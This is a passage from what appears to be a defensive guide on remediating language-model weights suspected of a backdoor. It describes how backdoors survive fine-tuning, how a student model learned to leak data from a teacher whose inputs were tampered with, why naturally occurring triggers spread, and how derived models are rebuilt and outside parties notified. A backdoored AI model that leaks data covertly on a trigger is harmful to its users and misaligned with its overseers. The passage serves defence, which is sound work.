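A decision about the suspect weights also affects everything the team made from them. Fine-tuning on a clean machine with clean data doesn't make a derived model safe. In the *Patronus* experiments, the backdoor often still worked after the model was adapted to new tasks. The attack's success rate was 76% on one set of film reviews, compared with 8% for a clean model, and 88% on offensive tweets, compared with 31%. A backdoor doesn't survive every adaptation, though. On a different set of film reviews, the rate was 11%, compared with 9% for a clean model.

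A model can also pick up hidden behaviour by training on text that the suspect model wrote. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker tampered with a teacher model's inputs while it generated training examples, and the student model learned to leak data. A backdoored teacher would normally show its hidden behaviour only when a prompt contained the trigger. A trigger that occurs naturally, such as a company's name in a file path, is therefore more dangerous, because it could appear in many of the generated examples without anyone putting it there.

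The suspect model may also have filtered training data for other models or graded their answers. Its scores could then have influenced what those models learned, even if their training data contains none of its text. Repeating the grading with a trusted model shows which decisions would have changed.

If the team retrains, it has to rebuild the derived models in the right order. Suppose it had made an assistant by fine-tuning the step-20,000 weights for 500 steps on 50,000 conversations that those weights had generated. It would first retrain the original model, then use it to generate new conversations, then repeat the fine-tuning. If each fine-tuning step takes as much compute as an original training step, repeating the fine-tuning adds 2.5% of the original run's compute.

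People outside the team may also have made derived models. NIST's draft recommends procedures for quickly telling internal teams and external suppliers about compromised models or data. The notice should include the digests of the affected weights files so people can search for exact copies. Fine-tuned, merged and quantized versions have different digests, so their owners have to check their records of which weights they started from.
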